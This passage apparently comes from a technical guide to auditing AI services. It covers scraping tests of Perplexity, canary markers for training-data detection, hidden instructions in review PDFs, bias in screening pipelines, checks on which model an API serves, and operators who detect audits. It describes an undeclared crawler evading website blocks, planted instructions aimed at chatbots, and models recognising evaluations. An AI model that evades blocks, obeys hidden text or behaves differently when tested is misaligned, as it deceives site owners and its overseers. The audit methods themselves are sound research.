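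Even with those checks, one marker could not identify who took the text from Google, because every scraper that requested the same results page could get the same post. Reddit relies on other evidence for this, including SerpApi's website, which lists Perplexity as a customer. Figures that Reddit obtained from Google by subpoena attribute about 3.1 billion automated visits to results pages containing Reddit data to the three scraping companies in the first 13 days of July 2025. If Google can tell the companies apart that well, it could in principle show each of them a slightly different version of a test post. The version that reached Perplexity would then indicate which company supplied it.

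On 31 July 2026 a federal court in New York largely refused to dismiss the case, according to internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*. The main surviving claims concern bypassing technical protections. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) says the court found it plausible that Perplexity had run the queries itself. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore lets Reddit try to prove its case, but it doesn't establish that the test post travelled the way Reddit alleges.

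### Cloudflare's test domains

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, tested Perplexity two months before Reddit sued. Some customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their pages after they had blocked its crawlers. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It banned automated visitors from each entire site in robots.txt, the file that tells them what they may read, and set up firewall rules to block the two crawlers that Perplexity publicly acknowledges. Then it asked Perplexity about the domains.

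Perplexity gave detailed answers about the content of Cloudflare's test websites. Cloudflare also observed that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, the sites received requests from a visitor that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. This visitor used network addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched addresses when blocked.

Cloudflare's evidence about the route is better than Reddit's, because Cloudflare could see both ends. Cloudflare also found that when it managed to block the undeclared visitor, Perplexity's answers became less specific and lacked details from the original pages. If the details had been reaching Perplexity some other way, the block shouldn't have made a difference.

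Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT as a comparison. ChatGPT's crawler read the ban in the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban but showed the crawler a page saying access was blocked, the crawler stopped again, and no other visitor tried to reach the site in its place. So an AI service could recognise and respect these blocks.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots* (2025) replied that its software visits a page only when a user asks for something, much as a human assistant would, and doesn't store the content or train on it. The test can't refute this, because Cloudflare named each domain in its questions to Perplexity. The test shows that Perplexity could obtain pages whose owner had banned automated visitors, but not that it collects such pages before anyone asks. The companies disagree about whether robots.txt should apply to a visit that a user requested.

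Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of confusing its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers for its customers on remote computers. Cloudflare had attributed 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day to Perplexity, whereas Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 a day through BrowserBase. If Perplexity is right, Cloudflare overestimated its traffic across the web, where many companies' requests are mixed together. But Perplexity's reply doesn't explain the visits to the test domains, whose names hardly anyone knew.

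Someone other than Perplexity could still have found the new domains, because public records often list new domains and automated scanners visit them. Cloudflare could have tested for this by setting up one more domain and never asking Perplexity about it. If the visitor disguised as Chrome had gone only to the domains in the questions, soon after each question, the visits would be hard to attribute to anyone else. Corral and colleagues don't report such a control.

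### Finding out whether a model trained on a text

Perplexity looked up the test pages and repeated what they said. A model trained on a text may never repeat it, so auditors check whether the model predicts the text better than it would have without that training. They measure this by the model's loss, a number that gets lower as the model gets better at predicting the words of a text.

In an ordinary membership inference test, an auditor measures a model's loss on a text, such as a newspaper article, and concludes that the model trained on it if the loss is low enough. But a low loss could also mean that the article is full of stock phrases or quotes a famous speech, and nobody knows how often the test gives a false positive. To find that error rate, the auditor would need versions of the model trained on everything except the article, which only the developer could make. Auditors often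 use articles published after the model's training instead, but these also differ in subject and vocabulary. A model may predict a report on the 2018 World Cup better than one on the 2026 World Cup without having trained on either. For reasons like this, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) rejects such tests as proof and recommends planting a random marker, or "canary".

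The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Generate N random strings by the same method, for example 1,000 strings of 40 characters.
2. Draw one at random, publish it, and keep the others secret.
3. When the model comes out, measure its loss on all N strings.
4. Rank the strings from lowest loss to highest and find the place of the published one.

If nothing about the draw has reached the model, the published string is equally likely to have any of the N ranks, so the chance that it ranks r-th or better is r/N. If it ranks fifth out of 1,000, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

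Some strings may well be easier for the model than others for reasons unrelated to training on them, perhaps because they resemble product codes. This doesn't affect the error rate, because some five strings must always take the first five places, and a random draw picks one of those five only once in 200 times. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the training data, because the randomness comes from the auditor's own draw. AdFisher's permutation test relied on random assignment in the same way.

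The auditor has to make the draw before the test and be able to prove it. Otherwise, a dishonest publisher could measure the loss on 1,000 strings, pick the lowest, and claim to have published that one. Giving a third party a sealed copy of the list and the draw in advance would prevent this. Accidentally publishing the other 999 strings would only weaken the auditor's evidence, because the model might learn those too.

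*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* notes that Meeus and colleagues had also proposed random markers, which they called copyright traps. But they did not rank the planted string against the alternatives or show how to limit false positives. An unusually low loss on a trap suggests that the model was trained on it, but without the ranking nobody can say how often a model would have a similarly low loss on a trap it wasn't trained on.

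A valid test can still miss most cases of training, because a model is trained on so much text that one random string on one page may leave no measurable trace. Repeating the string makes it easier to detect. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested markers spread over several documents from the same owner. The markers were either random sequences of characters or random substitutions of lookalike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", which readers wouldn't notice. Detection depended on the markers' length, the number of copies and interference between markers. More training data made the markers harder to detect, but they remained strong if the model grew as well.

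Wei and colleagues also tried the method on BLOOM-176B, a large model with public training data. As markers, they used SHA hashes that occurred naturally in the data. These are random-looking strings of letters and digits that software computes from files. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper could put one marker in 90 articles, but a writer with a single short story would have to post it on many websites to get that many copies into the data.

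Developers are also likely to remove those copies. They often deduplicate their training data, deleting repeated text to avoid wasted computation and memorisation. A marker shared by 90 different articles survives if they delete only identical documents, but if they also look for passages repeated across documents, the 90 copies may shrink to one. Lookalike letters scattered through different articles may escape a search for repeated passages, but a program that converts them to ordinary letters would erase the marker.

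An auditor can instead give each document its own marker and combine the results. Suppose ten documents each have an independently drawn marker, and three of the markers rank in the top 5% of their own lists. If the model had seen none of the documents, the chance of three or more markers ranking that high would be about 1.2%. Because the markers differ, deduplication wouldn't remove them, but the model would have to learn something from a single copy of each. Whether ten markers seen once each are easier to detect than one marker repeated ten times depends on the model and on how the developer cleaned the data.

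Auditors also need the loss, or at least the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and many commercial services don't provide them. An auditor who receives only text replies can give the model the first half of each string and see whether it completes the published one more accurately than the rest. The ranking works the same way, but the model would need to have memorised the string much more thoroughly.

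A positive result shows that information about the marker reached the model, but not how it got there. The developer's crawler may have visited the auditor's website, or the developer may have bought a dataset that included the page or trained on someone else's copy of it. To distinguish between these routes, the auditor would have to give each one its own marker, for instance one in the public version of an article and another in the version that goes to licensed customers.

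### Markers in papers sent for review

Organisers of academic conferences use markers to find reviewers who paste papers into a language model. They hide an instruction in the PDF, for example in tiny white letters, that asks any language model to include a particular phrase in its review. A reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chatbot and submits the answer may unknowingly include the phrase, which someone who read the paper and wrote the review unaided would have no reason to use.

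If every paper had the same phrase, such as "this work is a timely contribution", the organisers would accuse reviewers who happen to write that way. They can avoid this by drawing each paper's phrase at random from a long list, as in the rank test. If the list has 1,000 unusual phrases, most honest reviews will contain none of them, and a review that happens to contain one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the phrase drawn for its paper.

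That may not be strict enough for a large conference. If all 20,000 reviews were honest but each happened to contain one phrase from the list, the organisers would expect 20 false accusations. If they drew two phrases for each paper from separate lists of 1,000, and required both to appear, the expected number would fall to 0.02, even if every review contained one phrase from each list. As a control, they can also search each review for phrases assigned to other papers, which the reviewer should never have seen, to measure how often reviewers use the phrases by chance.

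Using a random phrase makes a coincidental match unlikely, but the phrase can still appear in a review for innocent reasons. A reviewer who notices the hidden text may quote it in order to report it. A blind reviewer may hear the instruction through screen-reading software and mistake it for the conference's guidance. Someone therefore needs to read each flagged review, and the reviewer should have a chance to explain before facing a penalty.

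The phrase also can't show whether a reviewer read the paper carefully and used a chatbot to tidy up the review, or never opened the file. Both reviewers have broken the rule if the conference bans all use of language models, but if it allows help with wording, the marker alone can't show which of them broke it. Some reviewers also object to being deceived by the organisers when they review for free. Announcing in advance that papers may contain markers would reduce the deception, but it would also prompt some offenders to look for the hidden text and delete it.

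Many offenders would still go undetected. A chatbot may ignore the instruction or warn the user about it, and a reviewer who types in a summary of the paper does not give it the marker at all. The number of flagged reviews is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many reviewers used a language model.

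## Finding which part of the pipeline causes the behaviour

An end-to-end test can show that changing a name changed the outcome, but not which stage of the pipeline was responsible. Suppose there are two versions of a screening service. In both, a filter discards some CVs, and a language model decides which of the rest to shortlist.

| Version | Name on the CV | Filter passes it | Model then shortlists it | Overall |
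|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased filter, fair model | Man's | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Biased filter, fair model | Woman's | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Fair filter, biased model | Man's | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Fair filter, biased model | Woman's | 80% | 25% | 20% |

If f(x) is the chance that the filter passes CV x, and m(x) is the chance that the model then shortlists it, the overall chance of being shortlisted is f(x) × m(x). An outsider can estimate only this product, not the two chances separately. If the chances in the table apply independently each time someone sends a CV, a million matched pairs would give very precise estimates of the 40% and the 20%, but would not show which stage rejected the women's CVs.

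The right repair depends on which part causes the behaviour. If the bias comes from an employer's filter, buying a better model will not reduce it. The cause can also affect who is responsible, since the filter may be the employer's own rule and the model the vendor's.

Knowing how the stages behave can help the auditor tell which one is biased. Suppose the auditor knows that the filter always treats the same CV the same way and that the model's answers vary. The auditor can then send each woman's CV 20 times. With the biased filter, about 60% of the CVs will never get through, and the others will succeed about half the time. With the biased model, only about 20% will never get through, and the others will succeed about a quarter of the time. But if the auditor is wrong about which stage is consistent, the same results will lead them to blame the wrong stage.

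Auditors can sometimes bypass a stage. For example, an auditor with an employer's account on a recruitment platform may be able to switch off the optional screening rules and see whether the gap remains. Timing can also help, because a refusal that arrives before a chatbot could have started writing probably came from a filter.

### Job adverts on Facebook

The AdFisher researchers had this problem with the adverts for highly paid jobs. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) made more progress with Facebook by buying their own adverts. HUD had recently sued Facebook over discriminatory advertising, and Facebook had replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery systems played a part.

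A Facebook advert goes through several stages. The advertiser chooses an audience, a budget and the content. Each time someone in that audience could see an advert, Facebook runs an auction that takes into account the bids and Facebook's estimate of how relevant each advert is to that person. Whether people click or scroll past can then influence who sees the advert next. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, changing one element at a time while keeping the audience the same.

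| What they changed | Who saw the adverts | Stage that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | From over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones | Competition from other advertisers |
| Content | Over 80% men for some bodybuilding adverts, over 90% women for some cosmetics adverts | Facebook's relevance estimate or people's reactions |
| An image that people could not see | Significantly different audiences for stereotypically male and female images | Facebook's automated relevance estimate |

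For the experiment in the last row, the researchers made the images more than 98% transparent. Each one looked like a blank white square to a person, but the file still held all the image data, so software that read the file must have caused the difference. The same method could also work on CVs. If adding a qualification in white text on a white background changes the outcome, software probably read it, because a recruiter would have missed it.

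The researchers also ran adverts for real jobs, again with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for jobs in the lumber industry, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies.

Facebook could still have argued that lumber adverts go to men because more men have the relevant experience, and American law lets employers favour people with qualifications that a job really requires. To address this argument, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised a matched pair of jobs. The two jobs had similar requirements, but the existing staff at the employers, or in the industries, had different proportions of men and women.

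| Job | Advert expected to reach more men | Advert expected to reach more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men | Instacart, where more than half were women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, where 19% of all staff were women | Netflix, where 35% of technical staff were women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, in an industry where women held 17.9% of such jobs | Reeds Jewelers, in an industry where women held 62% |

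Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same people, so the number of women online and the bids of rival advertisers affected both equally. If Facebook delivered the adverts based only on qualifications, the two should have reached about the same share of women.

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with a different audience each time. LinkedIn reports which counties an advert's viewers live in but not their gender, so the researchers uploaded the names of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half. A viewer's county then indicated their gender.

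On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant gap between the two adverts. The significance test assumes that views are independent, which only Facebook could check, but the repeated runs partly make up for this. For drivers and engineers, all six runs leaned the same way as the existing workforce, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. Imana and colleagues note that AlgorithmWatch, a European research and campaign group, had replicated the earlier Facebook findings with European audiences.

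On LinkedIn, one of the nine runs gave a barely significant result. With nine independent tests and no real effect, there is a 37% chance of at least one significant result. But the LinkedIn runs were too small to rule out a modest skew. In one run of the driver adverts, women accounted for 54.5% of the identifiable views of the Instacart advert and 49.2% of those for Domino's. That gap of 5 points is in the same direction as Facebook's but isn't significant (z = 1.59). For a run of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the gap would have to be at least about 9 points. LinkedIn had also hidden the county for more than 40% of the views.

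The advertiser's choice of objective seems to account for some of the skew on Facebook, but not all of it. In the runs above, the researchers had asked Facebook for "conversions", meaning people likely to apply, as most employers presumably would. When they asked for "reach", meaning as many viewers as possible, the gaps shrank but were still statistically significant in seven of the nine runs.

The pairing rules out qualifications as the explanation if the jobs require the same ones. It doesn't show what Facebook's software had learned. The software might have learned who already worked at each company, or that women were more likely to click on anything from Netflix than on anything from Nvidia.

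### The developer interface and the consumer product

An auditor can often test a chatbot through either its chat interface or a developer interface (API), which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that many researchers use the API because testing through the chat interface is difficult and costly. But the consumer product may add hidden instructions, web search, memory and filters, so a result from one may not hold for the other. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches that conclusion for benchmarks. It also cites research in which prompts sent directly to a model got different responses from the same prompts sent in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions, because the chatbots had personalised their answers.

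Companies raise this point when a test makes them look bad. In February 2024, a Meta spokesman called the findings of one election test "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024).

A similar dispute followed an October 2026 test of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote, carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of all the answers, and one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude, were wrong or outdated. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web.

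If so, the missing safeguards can't be the main reason for Claude's errors. The web results support that conclusion more firmly the more questions the testers asked there. Suppose they had asked only 30 and got 10 wrong answers. The error rate would be a third, as in the main test, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 51%. The safeguards could then have prevented a substantial share of the errors without the testers noticing.

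The two versions can also have similar error rates but make different errors. Web search might correct an outdated deadline but introduce a wrong polling place from an unreliable website. To detect this, an auditor could send every question to both versions at the same time and count the pairs of answers that disagree. If the answers differ, the auditor can add web search to the developer version, then a set of instructions, and see which addition makes the difference disappear.

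Whether an audit should use the consumer app or the developer interface depends on whose experience the auditors want to measure. Voters are likely to use the app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of American conversations in Claude's consumer app are specifically about elections or voting. But other companies build chatbots on the developer interface, and if Anthropic's safeguards are inactive there, those companies' customers don't have them. Errors found through the developer interface may therefore affect real people even if the app doesn't make them.

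### Whether the served model is the advertised one

Even someone who uses the developer interface can't see which model answers. Many companies sell access to models with openly available weights, such as Meta's Llama. They can save money by substituting a smaller model, or by quantising the advertised one, which means storing its weights less precisely. Auditors can rarely detect either change from a single response, so they compare many.

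Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several responses to each, and measures how similar any two responses are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic is

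average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the service's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

Suppose two trusted responses to the same prompt match at 20 positions on average, two responses from the service match at 30, and a trusted response and a service response match at 22. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then 20 + 30 − 2 × 22, or 6. If the service were running the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 20 and the statistic would be close to zero. A permutation test like AdFisher's, which here shuffles responses between the two samples, shows how large a value chance could produce.

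In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantised models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It detected swaps between unrelated models every time. It had only a 75% chance of detecting a swap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which a provider might well make to save money.

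The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine providers, in the summer of 2024. They accepted either full precision or the common 16-bit version as genuine, and flagged the 11 endpoints whose responses differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A flagged endpoint may still be serving the right model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But its responses were less varied than the genuine model's. In the published examples, its three continuations of the same passage all included a book from the same publisher and year, whereas the genuine model varied the details. Perplexity could have been running the right model at a lower temperature than the researchers had requested. An endpoint's distance from the genuine model was only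 moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming problems, so a flagged endpoint didn't necessarily give worse answers.

Passing a test doesn't prove that an endpoint serves the unmodified model. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was one of only two providers to disclose a change that could affect the output. It disclosed quantisation but passed every test, so either the tested endpoints weren't quantised or the test didn't detect it.

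Later researchers have tried to learn more from each query. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one response per prompt from the service. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the auditor also generates responses to that prompt on a local copy of the model, typically 100, and uses the copy's probabilities to work out where the service's response ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, as with a canary that a model has never seen. The auditor can use ordinary questions, which makes the test less conspicuous.

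Partial substitution is harder to detect than a complete swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined providers that send a random share of requests to a cheaper model and providers that quantise. Both practices can defeat tests that rely on text alone. Mixing works well against the MMD because, if a share s of the responses comes from the substitute, the statistic is only s² times as large as it would be for a complete swap. Replacing 30% of responses reduces it to 9% of that value, and replacing 10% reduces it to 1%. Other tests, including the betting test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, can handle mixing better.

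A more sensitive test is also more likely to flag honest providers, because they choose different temperatures, default instructions and repetition penalties. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these choices from model substitution by scoring how unlikely each response is under the advertised model, with higher scores for less likely responses. Suppose ten honest responses all score about 2.0. Lowering the temperature might move all ten to about 1.6, whereas using another model for three of them might raise those three to 3.5 and leave the other seven at 2.0. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints to measure false positives on real services.

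Tests that use a local copy of the model don't work for models such as GPT and Claude, whose weights are secret. The auditor can compare the service with its own earlier responses, but this shows only whether the service has changed. Consumer products are harder to test, because hidden instructions alter the text even when the model is the one advertised. A recruitment platform like Talenteria returns mostly scores, so the auditor has almost no text to compare. *DiFR* notes that both the MMD and the rank test check only whether the responses are statistically consistent with the advertised model. Stronger assurance, such as cryptographic proof, requires the provider's cooperation.

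### Looking between the stages

In the example at the start of this section, an auditor could identify the biased stage from data inside the screening service showing what share of women's CVs reach the model. If 40% do, the filter is biased, and if 80% do, the model is. But auditors seldom look at the links between stages. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together or how the system fits its surroundings. They narrowed 4,259 documents to 58, of which 65.5% proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one.

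The 58 are about 2% of the documents left after removing duplicates and retractions. The search also picked up irrelevant papers and ended in November 2024, so this figure isn't the share of AI audits that cover whole systems. Research that Davis and colleagues cite gives a better indication. It found that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Some audits that claim to assess a system also measure only the model. Davis and colleagues' example is an audit that reported only model-level measures, such as sensitivity, for systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer.

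Testing each part separately can miss faults that arise between them. A hospital's records might put the day before the month, while a diagnostic model reads the first number as the month. The records are correct and the model works perfectly on its own test data, but if a patient's symptoms began on 3 April, the model reads the date as 4 March.

An auditor who can read what passes between the stages can combine both kinds of test. They plant a matched pair of CVs at the start, save what each stage passes to the next, and look for the first stage where the two versions differ in more than the name. They also need to run the same CV more than once as a control, because a model's summaries can vary in wording even when the input is identical.

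## How tests are recognised and results altered

A planted input is informative only if the pipeline treats it like any other input. If something in the pipeline recognises the test, an auditor can get precise, repeatable results that reflect only how the operator treats auditors.

An automated abuse filter may block testers because they behave like spammers, even if nobody intends to deceive the auditor. Employees may learn what auditors look for. The model may also recognise a test from the input. The auditor's results then depend on how the filter, the employees or the model responds.

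| Response | What the auditor gets | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the tester | Missing answers | Suspended test accounts |
| Treating the tester specially | Answers that ordinary users would not get | Volkswagen's engines, Uber's Greyball |
| Repairing only what auditors test | Better results on the tested inputs, with less change elsewhere | Meta's Ad Library, according to its critics |
| Changing the system during the study | Results that may not apply before or after it | Facebook's feed in 2020 |

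### Filters that block testers by accident

Platforms run automated filters against spam, fraud and bulk scraping. Test accounts resemble the accounts these filters target because they are new, arrive in batches and behave repetitively. Some precautions, such as sending both members of a matched pair at the same moment from the same network, make the tests look more automated. Account suspensions have interrupted even the US government's tests of chatbots.

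Blocking distorts results most when it affects one side of a comparison more than the other. Suppose a screening service would shortlist half of all candidates regardless of name, but its fraud filter blocks 4% of the applications with A names and 10% of those with B names. If the auditor counts a blocked application as a rejection, the A versions are shortlisted 48% of the time and the B versions 45%. If the auditor drops every pair with a blocked member, the gap disappears.

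Which figure is right depends on why the filter blocked more B versions. If the names triggered the blocks, the filter will also block real applicants with B names, and the 3-point gap is a genuine finding. If the auditor sent the B versions from a busier network and that triggered the blocks, the gap is not evidence about real applicants. Auditors therefore need to record blocks separately from rejections and assign networks and devices at random. A filter that quietly limits an account instead of suspending it is harder to deal with because the auditor may never find out.

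### Volkswagen's engines and Uber's Greyball

The best-known case of a product behaving differently during a test comes from the car industry. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust from cars driven on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

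In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber's staff had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch the company's drivers operating without permission, including in Portland, Oregon. The app could show these officials cars that did not exist, and drivers cancelled on them. Uber replied that the tool denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including competitors, people who might harm drivers, and people taking part in official stings. Days later it said it would ban employees from using the tool against regulators.

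An operator's motives can be hard to establish from outside, as Greyball shows. The same software can be used to protect drivers from violent passengers or to avoid inspectors, depending on whose names are on its list.

### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Anyone can search it for a phrase such as "guaranteed profit" and see which adverts come up. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published on 31 December 2025, describes internal documents about how Meta's staff prepared for such searches.

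In 2024, adverts for fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements angered Japanese regulators. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Its staff also noticed that the regulators were using the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams.

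Meta's staff first identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam adverts in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking adverts from the library and from Meta's platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the keywords that regulators used. Reuters instead attributes the searches to Japanese users of the library in general, and reports that Meta believed regulators were seeing the same results.

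According to the documents, the aim was to manage the "prevalence perception" of scams and make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists." One memo reported that within a few months staff were finding fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days of the campaign. The memo also cited an interview in which a prominent legislator from Japan's ruling party said fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the verification rules Meta had feared. The ministry responsible declined to comment, so Reuters' report does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

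Meta later used the tactic elsewhere, and its documents mention a list of keywords for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". The company also changed the library so that searches showed only active adverts by default, which left out adverts Meta had already blocked. Each new search also made Meta's systems check the resulting adverts again, so a regulator who searched for scams triggered an extra round of enforcement on the adverts in the sample.

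Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading, because the company was also removing them from its systems overall. He argued that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

The searches are not a fair measure of progress, although Stone is right that the deletions were real. Suppose 10,000 scam adverts are running in a country and the popular searches find 1,000 of them. If staff delete those 1,000, the number of scams falls by 10%, but anyone repeating the searches finds none. The searches would still be informative if Meta had removed the other 9,000 at the same rate. To find out whether it had, a regulator would need to search for words that nobody had used before.

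Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year. This figure is more useful than the clean searches because it doesn't depend on the library. But it is company-wide and reflects all of Meta's measures against scams, so it can't show how much the search campaign achieved in Japan.

### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

An operator can also distort a study by changing the system while the study is under way, whether or not the study prompted the change. Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta agreed to run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In one, published by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues in *Science* in 2023, some users kept the usual feed, ordered by an algorithm, and others saw the newest posts first. Over three months, switching to the newest posts had no significant effect on political polarisation, but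 users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. This made the algorithm appear to protect against misinformation.

In 2024 Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, some of which reduced the amount of unreliable news the algorithm showed. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithmic feed that contained unusually little of this news. Godinot and colleagues cite the study as a case where an algorithm changed without notice while researchers were examining it.

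The timing of the emergency measures is not good evidence that Meta was trying to influence the research, because newspapers had reported some of the measures in November 2020 and the disputed election gave Meta an obvious reason for them. The comparison between the two feeds that users had was still fair, but its result may not hold for other periods. Randomly assigning feeds can show which one contained more unreliable news that autumn, but not which would have done so the following spring, after Meta had withdrawn the measures.

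Repeating identical inputs throughout a study could reveal the date of such a change, but not the reason for it.

### How few answers an operator has to change

An operator who knows which inputs are in the audit set can pass by changing some of the answers, without fixing the system. Godinot and colleagues calculate the smallest number of answers an operator must change to pass an audit that compares how often two groups get a favourable decision and fails the operator if the gap is above a set tolerance.

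Let d be the true gap on the audit set, ε the tolerance, and n_min the number of inputs in the smaller group. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Changing one answer changes one group's rate, and so moves the gap by at most 1/n_min.
2. Changing m answers therefore moves the gap by at most m/n_min.
3. Getting from d down to ε requires m/n_min ≥ d − ε, so m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number.

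With 400 inputs split equally between two groups, n_min is 200. If the gap is 0.01 above the tolerance, the operator has to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. With 4,000 inputs it would have to change 20, which is still only 0.5% of the total, so a larger audit set doesn't increase the share of answers the operator has to alter.

Cheating is easier when the groups differ in size. If the gap between two groups' rates is 5 percentage points above the tolerance, and each group has 200 inputs, at least 10 answers have to be changed to bring the gap within the tolerance. If one group has 360 inputs and the other 40, 2 changes are enough, because each answer in the smaller group moves its rate by 2.5 percentage points.

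A significance test can be even easier to defeat. In the earlier example of 400 matched pairs, 45 pairs favoured A and 25 favoured B. The operator would have to change 20 of the 800 answers to remove the whole 5-point gap. But if it rejected the A candidate in five of the pairs favouring A, the split would be 40 to 25. McNemar's test would then give z = 15/√65 = 1.86 and a p-value of about 0.06, and many auditors would report no significant difference.

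The formula describes the worst case, in which the operator knows the whole audit set and which group each input belongs to. Godinot and colleagues argue that this is often realistic for regulatory audits, because regulators usually announce them or make them easy to notice, and operators can often infer traits such as gender. An operator is much less likely to recognise a job applicant's two CVs among thousands. Check queries hidden in the audit set can catch widespread tampering, but a few of them will probably miss two altered answers out of 400.

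### How to tell whether a model recognises a test

If the model itself can recognise a test, no employee has to be involved. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from real use. A model with this ability may never consider whether a particular conversation is a test, and a model that does consider it may not change its behaviour. Researchers therefore measure evaluation awareness in several ways.

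The simplest way to measure how often a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions one. This count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The method is also limited because some models don't write out their reasoning, and others show users only a summary.

Another way is to give a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen because they worked well for that model. They then scored how well it ranked test transcripts above real ones, using AUC as in the hate-speech example, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues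 built on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models, and which model was in the conversation explained 11% of the variation in ratings. The models doing the rating may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

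Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for awareness of a test, even when the model writes nothing about it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviewed the transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

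### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

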